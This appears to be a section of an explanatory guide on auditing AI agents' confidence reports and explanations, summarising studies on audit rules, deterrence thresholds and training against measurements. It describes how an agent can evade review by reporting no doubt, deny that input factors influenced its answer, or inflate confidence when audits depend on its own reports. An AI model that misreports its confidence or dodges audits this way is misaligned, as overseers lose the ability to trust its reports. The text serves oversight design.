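The agent and the estimator may also have learned the same falsehoods, as several models can. A harm estimator trained on the same out-of-date manual as the agent will approve the mistakes that the manual leads the agent to make. Errors in the results used to fit a probe distort its estimates, just as marking errors distort trained confidence.

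### When training uses the measurement

Any of these measurements can become less accurate once it is used as a training target. If a developer rewards an agent for high agreement between its answers, or for a reassuring probe reading, training will favour whatever produces that result. The agent may become more reliable, or it may change in ways that improve only the measurement. This can happen without any intention to deceive, just as students drilled on past papers can improve their marks more than their knowledge.

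The same thing can happen without a direct reward. A developer who trains twenty versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best readings will tend to choose a version that the instrument overrates. The overseer should keep at least one measurement out of training and selection, and compare it regularly with real outcomes. If the readings used in training keep improving while the separate measurement and the outcomes don't, the overseer should stop trusting those readings.

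### Audits that don't depend on the report

The overseer can keep using the agent's confidence reports but check some closely and penalise false ones. Which reports she checks matters a great deal, because under a deferral rule the reviewer sees the cases that the agent calls doubtful, so an agent can avoid scrutiny by expressing no doubt.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied the same problem in a different kind of report. A model answers a question and then rates how much each part of the input influenced its answer. In one example, it chooses between two job candidates and rates the importance of lateness, experience and ethnicity. An auditor can test a rating by changing that part several times and counting how often the answer changes. The model loses points based on the squared difference between its rating and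 how often the answer changed.

Each test costs money, so the auditor might test mainly the parts that the model rates as important. But even an honest rating can lose points when tested. If a part changes the answer exactly half the time, three trials can never show a rate of one half, so an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average. A part rated zero, meaning it had no influence, isn't tested and loses nothing. The model therefore scores best by rating every part zero, even though the squared penalty is a proper scoring rule.

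Zhang and colleagues show that the auditor can fix this by spreading some of her tests evenly over all the parts, whatever the model reports. When she reserved 10% of her existing test budget for this, the model scored better by telling the truth than by denying everything in almost every case they examined.

Their theorem compares the truth only with complete denial, so they used a simulated agent to look for partial lies that might score better. The agent, which always chose the report with the best expected score, reported 63% of the parts truthfully when every test depended on its report, about 98% with the 10% reserve, and all of them when no test did.

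The reserve needed depends on how noisy the tests are. Suppose every part has the same influence and the auditor runs three trials per test. If each part changes the answer 90% of the time, a reserve of about 4% is enough to make telling the truth better than denying everything. If each part changes the answer half the time, the reserve must exceed 25%. Running ten trials per test would lower that minimum to about 9%.

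Zhang and colleagues also tested five commercial models. When the prompt listed the expected score for each possible report, the models nearly always chose denial under the faulty rule and the truth under the even one. When the prompt only described the rule, they adapted much less. Current models may therefore not detect this incentive by themselves, but Zhang and colleagues recommend removing it rather than relying on models to miss it.

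For a deferral rule, the equivalent is to reserve part of the reviewer's time for a random sample of all actions, including those for which the agent reports 99% confidence.

### How many audits are enough

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply an idea from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime to AI training. A rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the chance and size of the punishment. Audits therefore deter a false report if

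audit probability × penalty > gain from the false report.

If approval is worth 0.5 to the agent and the penalty is 10, the overseer must audit more than 5% of reports. Doubling the penalty to 20 lowers that threshold to 2.5%.

But larger penalties can weaken auditing. An auditor that is rewarded for catching false reports but loses something with each audit will stop auditing once false reports become rare, and the agent can then start lying again. In the equilibrium that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the share of false reports depends only on the auditor's own gains and losses. If the auditor gains 10 from each catch, loses 1 with each audit and has no penalty for false alarms, a tenth of reports are false. Doubling the agent's penalty halves the number of audits without changing that share.

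Agarwal and colleagues trained one small model to write programs and another to check them. To deal with this problem, they adjusted both models' rewards during training. They reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives in their comparison.

An overseer can also avoid the problem by announcing audit rates in advance and keeping to them, even after months without catching anyone. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out the best rates for such an overseer. It is aimed at programmes such as Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can't verify every claim, and applicants know this.

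In their model, people lie if the best available lie is worth more to them than an honest report. The people with the least to gain from honesty therefore lie, and they all choose whichever false claims are worth most after allowing for the risk of an audit. A good policy audits the most valuable claims most often. Suppose one permission is worth 0.5 to an agent, another is worth 2, and the penalty is 10. Auditing both at 5% would remove the expected gain from lying about the first but leave a gain of 1.5 from lying about the second. To remove both gains, the overseer needs to audit claims for the first at a rate of at least 5% and claims for the second at a rate of at least 20%.

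Audit rates can therefore depend on the report, as long as they rise with how much the agent gains from it. A deferral rule that reviews only low-confidence cases does the reverse. Das and colleagues also prove that the overseer would do no better by waiting to see all the reports before setting the rates, assuming, among other things, a population so large that no single agent affects the overall pattern.

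### What an audit can prove

Das and colleagues assume that an audit reveals whether a claim was false. An official can check a bank balance, but a single outcome can't show that an agent inflated its reported probability, because an agent that honestly reports 0.9 will still fail one time in ten.

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent inflated a real confidence of 0.7 to 0.9. A failure is three times as likely if the agent inflated its confidence (30% rather than 10%), so seeing one should raise her estimate to 43%. The agent is still more likely to have been honest and unlucky. She would need many outcomes to be sure that the reports were too high, as the earlier calculations for the approval model showed.

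She could instead penalise every failure that an audit finds, without trying to decide whether the report was honest. With approval worth 0.5 and a penalty of 10, auditing a random 25% of approved actions would make an agent with a 0.8 chance of success break even, because 0.25 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.5. An agent with a lower chance would do better to accept a review. But she would need five times as many audits as if each one could expose a false report. An honest agent with a 0.9 chance would also lose an average of 0.25 per approved action to penalties for bad luck, which is half the value of approval.

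An evaluator can test a forecast made before the work starts by having the agent repeat the task. An agent that reports 0.9 confidence should succeed in about 45 of 50 fresh attempts. If its true success rate were 90%, it would succeed in 35 or fewer less than once in 10,000 such tests. A result that low shows that the forecast was too high, but not why. Repeating the task can't test the agent's confidence in a finished patch, because that particular patch either works or doesn't.

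A single audit can establish whether an agent's claim is true if the claim is about a fact rather than a probability. An overseer can check the command log to see whether the agent ran the tests it listed, or the original folder to see whether an attached file is the one the user asked for. Overseers should impose a large penalty after one audit only for false factual claims, and should judge confidence figures over many cases.
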